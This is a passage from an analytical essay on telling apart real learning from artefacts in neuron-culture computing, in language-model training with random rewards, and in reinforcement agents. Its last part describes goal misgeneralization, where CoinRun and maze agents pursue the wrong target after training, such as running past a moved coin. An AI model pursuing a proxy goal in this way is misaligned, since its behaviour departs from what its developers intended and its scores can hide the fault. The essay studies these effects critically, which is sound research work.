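The software's memory seems to have lasted longer than the organoid's. Robbins and colleagues plot the values of the training patterns across whole experiments with many cycles, which suggests that the software kept these values through the rests while the organoid went back to baseline. If so, the saved values might partly explain why uninterrupted adaptive training did better. The team could test this by erasing the values before each cycle and measuring how much of the advantage disappears.

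The experimenters also contributed by choosing which neurons to use. Before training, they measured how often a pulse to one neuron made another fire within a few milliseconds, and they chose input and output neurons with strong links. If the pole never stayed up for ten seconds in the first cycle, they chose different neurons. The strength of the links accounted for about 45% of the variation in performance in each experiment's best cycle, so some of the ability to balance the pole was in the wiring before training began.

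The goal of keeping the pole up appears only in R, the score the software uses. If a programmer redefined R as the time the pole spent leaning left, the software would start to favour bursts that made the pole lean left, and nothing in the organoid would counteract the change. Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved in the study, told UC Santa Cruz that such circuits have "no goals to pursue". "Goal-directed" describes the organoid and its software together better than the organoid alone.

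### Doom through a dish of neurons

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player explores corridors and shoots enemies. They played "not very well", as Hashemi (2026), in *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*, puts it. The notes that accompany the code, by the independent researcher Sean Cole (Cole, in *doom-neuron*), describe a chain with three parts that can all change:

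- The encoder, a neural network, takes in the game screen and the distances to nearby walls. It decides which electrodes to pulse, how fast and how strongly.
- The neurons respond to those pulses. They also receive feedback pulses that depend on how the game is going.
- The decoder counts the neurons' spikes and turns them into actions.

Proximal Policy Optimization, one of the algorithms Khajehnejad and colleagues compared with DishBrain, trains the encoder. When the game goes better than expected after a pattern of pulses, the algorithm makes that pattern more likely in similar situations.

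An encoder of this kind could learn to play the game even if the neurons it stimulates never learn anything. Suppose that, six times out of ten, pulsing electrode 3 happens to make the "turn left" neurons fire more than any other group. The encoder can learn this by trial and error, then pulse electrode 3 whenever an enemy appears on the left. Cognitive Wonderland points out that the encoder has eight output channels and the game has seven actions. On this view, the encoder uses the neurons as an unreliable game controller with eight buttons for seven actions.

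### What the ablations rule out

An ablation removes or disables part of a system to see what depends on it. Cole built two into the code, one that replaces all the spike counts with zeros and one that replaces them with random numbers. Cole reports that the system learned nothing in either case and concludes that the neurons do the learning.

That does not follow. In the version shown in the video, the decoder computes a score for each action as a weighted sum of the spike counts:

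score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

The decoder has no constant term, so if every s is zero, every score is zero, whatever the weights are. The decoder then cannot favour any action and so cannot learn. According to the code in the project's Mintlify documentation, the random numbers lie between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to the game. With these, the decoder can learn at most a fixed mixture of actions, such as turning and firing constantly.

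Both ablations are evidence that the decoder doesn't play the game by itself. But they replace the signal after it has left the neurons, so they also stop the encoder from influencing the game. The result would be the same if the encoder had done all the learning, so it doesn't show that the neurons learned.

Cole's separate reply about the encoder is that neurons change as they receive feedback, so the same pulses produce different spikes at different points in training. The reward also still improved when the team froze the encoder's weights.

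The first part shows that the neurons change, but not that the changes help. They could make the neurons harder to use, like a controller whose buttons keep moving. The improvement with a frozen encoder is much better evidence, because the encoder could not have learned during that test. But Cole gives no figures for how large the improvement was, how long it took or how many cultures showed it. It is also unclear from the notes whether the team froze the decoder, whose weights keep changing by default. If both were frozen, any remaining improvement would have to come from the cells, and a replay control could then show whether it was more than drift.

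No comparison shows how well the encoder plays when it controls the actions directly, without the neurons. According to Cognitive Wonderland, it would probably play better. If so, the neurons might still be learning, but they would make the whole system worse.

### Six hundred runs with no neurons

Much of the press interest came from a remark in Cole's notes about an optional, more complex decoder, not the simple one in the video. Cole wrote that this decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning the part of a network that chooses actions, and thought random spikes from the company's simulator might have caused the problem. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, took the remark to mean that the software might be learning to bypass the neurons.

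Buntz then tested the code and described the results in the R&D World magazine article *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (2026). The test consisted of 451 runs on a powerful graphics processor and 150 on a laptop. The lowest possible score was −1,000, and Buntz counted anything above −600 as a breakthrough. The table gives the results from the graphics processor.

| What the decoder received | Runs above −600 | Best score |
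|---|---|---|
| The unaltered signal | 27% | −100 |
| Random numbers | 7% | −330 |
| Zeros | 8% | −380 |

The agent never killed an enemy in any of them, so a better score meant surviving longer. Buntz concludes that the decoder does not play on its own and that the structure of the signal matters, but says that software alone cannot show whether living neurons learn.

The results are a problem for Cole's argument because the unaltered signal beat both ablations even though no run used living cells. A gap of this kind can therefore appear without any neurons to do the learning. Even the claim about structure is doubtful. Without a chip, the spikes presumably came from the company's simulator, which Cole notes produced random spikes. If so, Buntz compared two kinds of noise. Spike counts are whole numbers, while the ablation uses fractions between 0 and 1, and that difference could affect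 how the decoder learns.

There were also fewer independent runs than the headline figure of 451. Buntz used 15 random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and ran ten episodes per seed with each of three kinds of signal. That makes 450 episodes, so the 451 "runs" appear to be single episodes. Whatever the signal, performance improved quickly with some seeds and stayed flat for all ten episodes with others. The sample for each kind of signal is therefore closer to 15 than to 150.

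### Searching 1,296 settings

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), of Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, avoided the main problem with the Doom system. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, they kept the encoder, decoder and feedback rules fixed throughout each trial, so only the cells could change. Between trials, however, software searched for the settings that worked best.

The cultures moved a simulated agent around a six-by-six grid to find food. At each step, a sensor detected whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. One group of electrodes sent this to the culture as a pulse rate. With a range of 4 to 60 pulses a second, 4 meant left, 32 meant ahead, and 60 meant right or behind. Three other regions of the chip corresponded to turning left, moving forward and turning right, and the agent made the move whose region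 was most active relative to its usual level. The culture received five bursts of regular pulses after a reward and random pulses otherwise.

The team varied six settings, such as the highest pulse rate and the strength of the pulses, which gave 1,296 combinations. In the first stage, the team tested them on 16 cultures in single episodes of 30 steps. In the second, it tested a shortlist of 64 on ten other cultures, in episodes of 150 steps or in five episodes of 30. Zhou and colleagues reported 12 combinations that consistently beat the baselines. The whole project took over 4,000 hours.

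A search this large will produce winners even if no culture ever learns. If each combination gets one test with a 5% false-positive rate, the expected number of false positives is

1,296 × 0.05 ≈ 65.

Retesting those 65 with fresh cultures would leave about three, and a second retest would leave 0.16 on average, so the number of rounds matters more than the number of hours.

The team produced the shortlist by narrowing the range of each setting, which happened to leave 64 combinations, rather than by keeping everything that passed a 5% test. Their first-stage benchmark was also stricter than 5%, since a top result had to beat 99% of the scores from simulated random spikes. But a single episode of 30 steps is weak evidence of learning, because it favours settings in which a culture's existing wiring already sends the agent the right way.

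The second stage was a real test of the shortlist because it used different cultures and four repeats of each combination. If 12 out of 64 had each passed an independent 5% test, chance would be a poor explanation, since it would produce only about three passes. Zhou and colleagues say that learning was reproduced in the new cultures and that the best settings therefore seem to transfer.

The final 12, however, came from that same second stage, and Zhou and colleagues report no further round for them, so their scores are probably too high. If all 64 combinations were equally good and trial scores were normally distributed, the best 12 after four repeats each would still average about 0.7 single-trial standard deviations above their true level. Testing the 12 again and using only the new scores would remove this bias.

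The food also appeared in the same sequence of places in every episode. The system could therefore score well with many different cultures by moving in a way that suited those places, such as going forward a lot, without using the sensor. Changing the food positions would reveal such a habit, which repeating the test with new cultures cannot do.

### Rising curves from drift and selection

Zhou and colleagues checked that the cells were responsible by measuring how often the agent's action matched the sensor reading, which would happen 33% of the time by chance. The table shows the best and worst 1% of results from the five-episode experiment, along with two controls.

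| Group | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Worst 1% | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Chip without cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Best 1%, actions reassigned | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |

The rise in the first row is the main evidence of learning, and nearly all of it comes in the last episode. In the best 10% of results, the rise is smaller, from 35% to 42%.

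Drift and selection together could produce a similar pattern. For example, cultures might all start at 33%, with half drifting up by 3 points an episode and half drifting down, for reasons unrelated to the feedback. Over five episodes, the first half would end at 45% and average 39%, and the others would end at 21% and average 27%. A researcher who ranked them by overall performance would find that the best results rose and the worst ones fell. Zhou and colleagues take the fall in their worst group as evidence that the cells were adapting, though not to the task, but drift could also cause it. Five episodes with the winning settings lasted between about 23 and 38 minutes, which is long enough for a culture to drift. A fair baseline would be the best 1% of results from cultures that received a replay of the same pulses.

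The controls are not enough to resolve this question. The chip without cells scored far below chance, and most of its trials showed no change from episode to episode, which suggests it kept repeating one action. This control shows the hardware cannot play by itself, but it provides no evidence about drift in living cells.

For the last row, the team took the recordings of the best results and assigned the three regions to the three actions in the five wrong ways. Zhou and colleagues treat the loss of the upward trend as evidence that the cultures had learned the right assignment. In fact the average has to behave like this. At any step one region is the most active and one action is correct, and exactly two of the six possible assignments link them. If the true assignment is right in a share a of the steps, the five wrong ones must average

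(2 − a) / 5.

For the last episode a is 0.528, which gives 0.294, the figure Zhou and colleagues report. This control falls whenever the true score rises, whether the cause is learning, drift or luck. Training new cultures with the actions reassigned from the start would be a real test of learning, because a culture that can learn should learn the new arrangement too.

In the separate results for each assignment, about two-thirds of the upward trend remained when the team swapped left and right but kept forward the same. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to moving forward at the right moments. The feedback may be the reason. Apart from the food itself, the reward depended on a change in the smell's strength, which their formula bases on distance alone. Turning on the spot doesn't change the distance to the food, so even a correct turn would have brought random pulses.

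### A fair opponent?

Zhou and colleagues also trained a Deep Q Network, an algorithm that uses a small neural network to estimate the value of each action. Given the same number of steps, the cultures scored 1.18 times as high as the algorithm in the long episode and 1.25 times as high over the five short ones. The algorithm needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures' scores.

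The comparison favored the algorithm in some ways. The team tried about 9,500 settings for it, far more than for the cultures, and tuned it for the short training time. They also compared the same top percentages of results from each, so selection should have inflated the results of both.

The choice of software to compare the cultures with is harder to defend. The sensor has three readings and the agent has three actions, so a learner could store everything it needs in a table of nine numbers. That is far less to learn than a neural network requires, and 150 steps allow an average of more than 16 tries per entry. Zhou and colleagues left out table-based methods, saying they cannot capture the complex dynamics of learning in neural networks. That is a reason to study neural networks, but showing that the cultures learn quickly requires comparing them with the simplest software that can do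 the job.

### Taking a mixed system apart

An experimenter can freeze each part that can change, replace it with something that cannot learn, or remove it. Freezing a part shows whether the system still improves when that part cannot change. In the Doom system, the experimenter could replace the neurons with a fixed electronic circuit that turns pulses into spikes. If the encoder learned just as fast through the circuit, the system would not need the neurons to learn. Removing the neurons and connecting the encoder directly to the actions would show whether the neurons help at all.

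Swapping trained and untrained parts gives a more direct answer. Suppose that a trained encoder and a trained culture score 100 together, while an untrained pair scores 20. The two mixed pairs then show where the improvement is:

| Encoder | Culture | Score if only the encoder learned | Score if only the culture learned | Score if each adapted to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Untrained | 100 | 20 | 20 |
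| Untrained | Trained | 20 | 100 | 20 |

Ideally, the untrained culture should be the same culture before training. Every culture is wired differently, so an encoder that had learned to work with one might fail with another even if the cells had learned nothing. An organoid's performance returns to baseline after 45 minutes of rest, so Robbins and colleagues could pair the same rested organoid with either the software's accumulated values or a blank set, and compare how quickly it improves.

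None of these tests helps if researchers apply them only to their best results and then report the same data. They have to fix the settings before the confirming run begins. Zhou and colleagues could test twelve combinations four times each in only 48 trials, compared with 256 in their second stage. They could also use new cultures and put the food in a different place.

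## Language models that improved on random rewards

Software can also improve at a task for reasons that have little to do with its feedback. In 2025 researchers rewarded a language model at random during training, and its score on a mathematics test rose about three-quarters as much as when they rewarded correct answers. Random reward serves as an open loop, like those in the neuron culture experiments.

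A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict huge amounts of existing text, which is called pretraining. Many then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model answers a problem, and a program checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. Training then makes the tokens in rewarded answers more probable.

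### Five ways to reward an answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised for mathematics. They varied what earned a reward and kept the training problems and settings the same. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems.

| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
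|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Correct ones | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a wrong answer the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with a final answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The abstract of the February 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' paper repeats the figures for ground truth and random reward. The other three figures come from the first version, dated June 2025.

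The gain from rewarding incorrect answers is especially hard to reconcile with the view that the model learned to pursue its reward, since such a model should have become worse at the test. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning.

The frequency of the random rewards made little difference. The model improved by 15 to 20 points even when each answer had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward, although training then took longer to work. With no rewards at all, the model didn't change, because the algorithm learns only from differences between rewards. A language model therefore doesn't have the kind of drift that is a problem in experiments on neurons, but its score can still wander once random updates begin.

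General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Models from two other open families, Llama and OLMo, mostly stayed the same or got worse with random, incorrect or format rewards. Shao and colleagues attributed the difference to what each family had learned in pretraining.

### The habit that grew

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It could not run the code, so it made up the output. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

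If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have added

(0.956 − 0.65) × (60.9 − 28.0) ≈ 10 points,

or about half the gain from random reward. But this is only a correlation, since the model may have used code on easier problems. A better test is to make the model use code without any training. When the researchers forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the score rose by 15.0 points. The same sentence cost Llama3.1-8B-Instruct 21.6 points.

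They also tried withholding rewards from answers that contained the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected if the gain came from code. The incorrect reward still helped as much as before on MATH-500, so code cannot be the whole explanation. One OLMo model used code in 98% of its answers and did worse with code than without it. For that model, withholding rewards from answers containing "python" turned losses from the format and incorrect rewards into gains of 8.9 and 5.5 points.

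### How a coin toss can strengthen a habit

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each problem.
2. The software rewards some of them, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result is positive for answers that did better than the group and negative for those that did worse.
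3. It raises the probability of every token in the positive answers and lowers the probability of every token in the negative ones.
4. It makes several updates from the same batch of answers. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its value when the model wrote the answers, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. This limit is called clipping.

Without clipping, the updates from random rewards cancel on average. The algorithm makes rewarded answers more likely and unrewarded answers less likely, and most answers in both groups are correct. So the fact that most rewarded answers are correct doesn't explain why random rewards work.

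Clipping upsets the balance. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answers. The average push under random reward is then

- upward if R is below 0.8, because clipping has removed the downward pushes
- zero if R is between 0.8 and 1.2
- downward if R is above 1.2, because clipping has removed the upward pushes.

This affects likely and unlikely tokens differently because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token that starts at 0.85. Its probability can never reach the upper limit of 1.02, so the average push on it is never downward. For a token that starts at 0.02, the average push turns downward as soon as its probability passes 0.024. They suggest that, over many updates, likely tokens gain at the expense of unlikely ones, and the model does more of what it already did, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included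 writing code.

Without clipping, random reward brought no reliable improvement. However, two of the three methods for removing clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could itself explain a flat score. The third kept the number of updates but made training erratic, and a few of those runs reached high scores by chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO was erratic even with clipping. Random reward improved the model under one random seed and made it worse under another. With two algorithms that lack GRPO's shortcuts, the score stayed flat on random reward and rose only with ground truth. The researchers also tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good options, with no language involved, and it drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start.

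Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping matters but calculate that its direct effect is too weak to teach the model anything useful. They argue that clipping lowers the model's entropy, making its answers less varied. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this drop to the upper clipping limit and the opposite effect to the lower one. Chen and colleagues stress that less variety does not by itself improve the answers, which is consistent with the OLMo model, whose dominant habit was a bad one.

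### Had the model seen the test?

The habit that random rewards strengthened may have been recalling memorized problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each test problem and let them continue. The researchers compared results on MATH-500 with results on LiveMathBench, whose problems came out after the Qwen2.5 models.

| Test | Model | Reproduced the rest of the problem exactly | Gave the correct answer |
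|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench | Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

A model could hardly finish more than half the problems word for word unless they had been in its pretraining text. This overlap is known as contamination. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic, which it could not have seen. The model improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones, and its performance collapsed when they rewarded wrong answers. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

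The evidence of contamination is strong, but the arithmetic experiment does not show that memory explains the whole gain. Besides being new to the models, its long sums with decimal answers are a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, and a style of reasoning that helps with competition problems may not help much with them. Two editions of the same competition make a closer comparison. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Shao and colleagues found that random reward added 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than ground truth changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This also suggests that memory contributed to the gain, though each edition has only 30 questions.

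Shao and colleagues found some evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was not simply recalling answers. It stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which it could not have done with stored answers. But it stopped using code when the same problems were given a different story, so its use of code seems to have depended on familiar wording. Memory and code may be compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues found Python in some of the solutions the model produced from partial problems, and they suspect it had seen worked solutions in pretraining.

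Later work has not settled the dispute. Chen and colleagues report gains from random reward in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, and argue that contamination cannot explain all of them. Some of their models were distilled, meaning trained on another model's answers, so a Llama model in their study may have had habits that those in earlier studies lacked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network and attributes them to memorisation. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned to reason better would produce the same pattern, so this definition assumes much of what the study sets out to explain.

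### What is left after subtraction

The simplest way to use random reward as a control is to subtract its gain from the gain with ground truth:

29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points.

By this calculation, only about a quarter of the improvement depended on rewarding the right answers. The subtraction does answer the common objection that the starting score was too low. Both runs began from the same model, so a different starting score would change both gains equally and leave the gap between them at 7.7 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers with official and standardised results and found them too low. The starting score is also fragile. In Shao and colleagues' own tests, putting meaningless Latin placeholder text before the problems raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 68.8%. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* estimates that a fairer starting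 point would shrink the gain from random reward to about 5 points.

Even so, 7.7 is a rough measure of how much the model learned from the reward. With only 500 questions, sampling error alone could move it by about 5 points either way, and differences between training runs add to that. The subtraction also removes any improvement that random reward produces too, even though ground-truth reward would favour code anyway, because answers with code are right more often. For the algorithms that stayed flat on random reward in Oertell and colleagues' experiments, the same subtraction would leave nearly the whole gain, so the result depends on the algorithm as well as the reward.

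Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, points out that the difference also mixes two kinds of feedback. A model can improve by moving towards its own most common answer, which needs no answer key. Majority-vote reward measures this, so Shao and colleagues' figures split into

27.1 − 21.4 = 5.7 points from the model's own majority

29.1 − 27.1 = 2.0 points from knowing the correct answers.

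In Gao's simulations, the share that came from correct answers ranged from 5% when the model's most common answer was usually right to 139% when it was usually wrong. The share exceeded 100% in the second case because majority voting made the model worse. Random reward made no difference in these simulations, so they don't reproduce the effect that Shao and colleagues found.

Coin-toss rewards also change which problems the model learns from. With real rewards, if all 16 answers to an easy problem are correct, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. Sixteen coin tosses come out the same only about once in 33,000 times, so random rewards update the model on many problems where real rewards would not. A closer control would work out the real rewards and then shuffle them among the 16 answers to each problem. This would keep the number of rewards per problem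 and remove only their connection with correctness.

### Pigeons fed by a clock

Psychologists had a similar argument about pigeons. B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described hungry birds that received food at regular intervals, whatever they did. The birds developed set routines, such as turning counter-clockwise. Skinner argued that conditioning requires only that food follow a response closely in time. A bird that happened to be turning when food arrived would turn more often, so it was more likely to be turning when food next arrived.

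Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the work in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971) and recorded when each behaviour occurred. Some activities came just after food, while another, which they called the terminal response, came late in the interval and lasted until the next delivery. *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* (Steele, 2019) describes one bird that had settled on another response just before food when pecking at the wall abruptly replaced it, and reports a similar change in the other five birds. On Skinner's account, the established response should have persisted because food kept following it, whereas pecking had been rare. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe an alternative in which terminal responses are built from parts of the bird's natural reaction to food.

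Different pigeons should develop different routines if accidents of timing create them, but similar ones if the food draws out behaviour the birds already have. Training runs with different random seeds allow the same comparison. Shao and colleagues' runs with clipping all improved, which suggests that training drew out something already in the model. Their erratic runs without clipping look more like the accidents Skinner described, as does the drop in performance that Oertell and colleagues saw under one seed. The parallel is loose because the pigeons rarely pecked at first, while the model already used code in most of its answers.

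### From better scores to goals

The summary accompanying the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random and other uninformative rewards as a standard control. These controls are also useful for testing claims about goals. Suppose a developer rewards correct answers and concludes from the higher score that the model now aims to be correct. If random rewards raise the score just as much, the higher score is not evidence that rewarding correct answers gave the model that aim. If rewarding correct answers raises the score more, the extra improvement depended on feedback, but the feedback may only have strengthened a useful habit.

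Even if random and ground-truth rewards produced equal gains, the model could still have a goal. It could have acquired one in pretraining, and almost any further training might bring it out. Models with equal scores can also work differently. Under ground-truth reward, the model's use of code reasoning rose quickly, then declined as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Under random reward, it stayed high. A developer who believes that training created a goal should therefore compare scores and also give the randomly rewarded model the same behavioural tests.

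One such test for Qwen2.5-Math-7B would use new problems where writing code leads to the wrong answer but ordinary reasoning leads to the right one. A model with only a coding habit would keep writing code, while a model trying to be correct should switch to ordinary reasoning, provided it could tell that the code was failing.

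## The game agent that ran past the coin

If two things always occur together in training, a perfect score may not show which one a system has learned to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. Their agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and carried on to the end.

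### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles. The only way to earn points is to touch the coin, which earns 10 points and ends the level. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not rely on memorised routes. In all of these levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places and tested the agent without further training.

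They call this goal misgeneralization, when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. By contrast, an agent that falls into a pit fails because it lacks skill.

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The 3.6-point gap is too large to be chance with so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and lava.

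The other 41% includes any levels where the agent died or got stuck, as well as those where it ran past the coin. But many of the missed coins were within reach, since another agent, which the same team developed to tell the two goals apart, got the coin in 71.70% of levels after a person specified the right goal.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

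### Why the original score could not reveal the problem

On the original levels, an agent that has learned to get the coin and one that has learned to reach the end do the same things and earn the same reward. We could not tell them apart even with a million new levels if the coin were still at the end. The level also stops as soon as the agent touches the coin, so nobody sees what it would have done next.

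Even a few levels with the coin elsewhere barely affect the average score. Suppose they make up 2% of the total, and an agent that ignores the coin still picks it up in 59% of them by accident. Compared with an agent that always gets the coin, it loses only

0.02 × (1 − 0.59) = 0.8 percentage points.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). If training accepts any policy within some margin of the best possible score, and levels where the two goals call for different behavior are rarer than that margin, training can accept a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent with the wrong one.

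These results show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training needed about 10% of such levels in two games but only 1% in a third, so the 2% that helped in CoinRun is not a general rule.

If both goals earn the same reward, something else has to decide between them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model in which an agent is a mixture of fixed policies. Each policy has a strength s, and its share w of the agent's behaviour is proportional to eˢ. Training changes the strength at the rate

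w × (r − r̄),

where r is the policy's average reward and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. When two policies earn the same r, the one with the larger share gains strength faster.

For example, suppose that "go right" starts with a 10% share of the agent's behaviour and "get the coin" with 5%, that both always succeed, and that the remaining 85% earns nothing. When the agent succeeds 95% of the time, "go right" has a share of about 86% and "get the coin" about 9%. The ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 10:1, even though both earn the same reward. A real network does not contain a fixed menu of policies, but the model shows how an early advantage could determine which one the agent learns. Going right may have had an early advantage because it doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin.

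### The end of the level, or just rightwards?

Running past the coin shows that the coin was not the agent's main target. The agent might have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it might have had a habit of moving right and dodging obstacles, or some mixture of tendencies. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than they estimated an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have attracted the agent somewhat.

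They tested one version of the first explanation, that the agent wanted to be at the wall at the end, by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. An agent with that goal should have stopped there or come back.

The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward. Its prediction was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the critic's output and the agent's behaviour indicated different targets, neither of them the coin.

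The permeable wall favours "move right" over "go to the wall", but an agent that wanted to get as far right as possible would also have gone through. Armstrong and colleagues show an agent jumping against a solid right-hand wall with the coin behind it, and this fits both explanations too. Two further tests would separate them better:

- Mirror the level, so that the agent starts on the right and the end is on the left. An agent that recognises the end of a level and wants to reach it should go left, while one that only moves right should stay where it is.
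- Block the way so that the agent has to go left for a while to get further right. A habit of moving right would leave it pressed against the obstacle. The agent would first need practice at detours in some other setting, because otherwise a failure might only show that it lacked the skill.

The devaluation test is harder to adapt. A rat can learn, away from the lever, that a food now makes it ill. The CoinRun network chooses each move from the current image alone, and its connections no longer change after training, so it cannot store the fact that an outcome has lost its value. More training could teach it to avoid coins, but that would also directly change its responses to them, which the test is meant to leave unchanged.

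Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It checks whether an "agent" pursuing some reward or a "device" following a fixed table of responses better explains a path. In a grid world, the test classed paths to the wrong place as the work of an agent, with a probability of 0.9999. However, the researchers had generated these paths by rule and did not apply the test to the CoinRun network. The device could also sense only the type of square in front of it, so the test could easily class a habit as an agent if the habit used more information.

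### Cheese, gems and keys

In another of the paper's games, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was moved, the mouse still went to the corner. As in CoinRun, the behavior is ambiguous, because the mouse might have the goal of reaching the corner or just tend to go up and right.

In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line that appeared in random places, so no direction was favoured. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A habit of moving one way could not produce this, because the agent had to find the gem and navigate to it. But it could still have had a fixed attraction to yellow, like the pigeon's attraction to its food signal.

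In the third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying. That looks more like attraction to the sight of a key than an understanding of what keys are for. A language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) was also drawn to a key that opened nothing.

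It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the gem. They then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs. For each agent, they used its choices in some of the pairs to give every object a single score. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

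The agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations that training had never covered. Goals would produce that consistency, but so would fixed attractions of different strengths. Many agents also had a second stage of training with a different target, and afterwards they still favoured features of the first. A developer who knows only the last stage of training could therefore misjudge what an agent will go for. These results come from toy mazes, though, with one type of network and one training run per agent.

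### Moving the target inside the network

Researchers can interfere with a rat's brain as well as test its behaviour. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, reports that lever pressing looks habitual after researchers disrupt the prefrontal cortex and goal-directed after they disrupt the striatum's dopamine supply. An artificial network is much easier to interfere with, because researchers can read and change every number in it.

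*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In training, the cheese had been somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In the test, the agent ran about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had a mixture of tendencies. Three measures of distance in the maze predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. For a given path length, the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line.

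About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested whether these channels affected the agent's behaviour in several ways:

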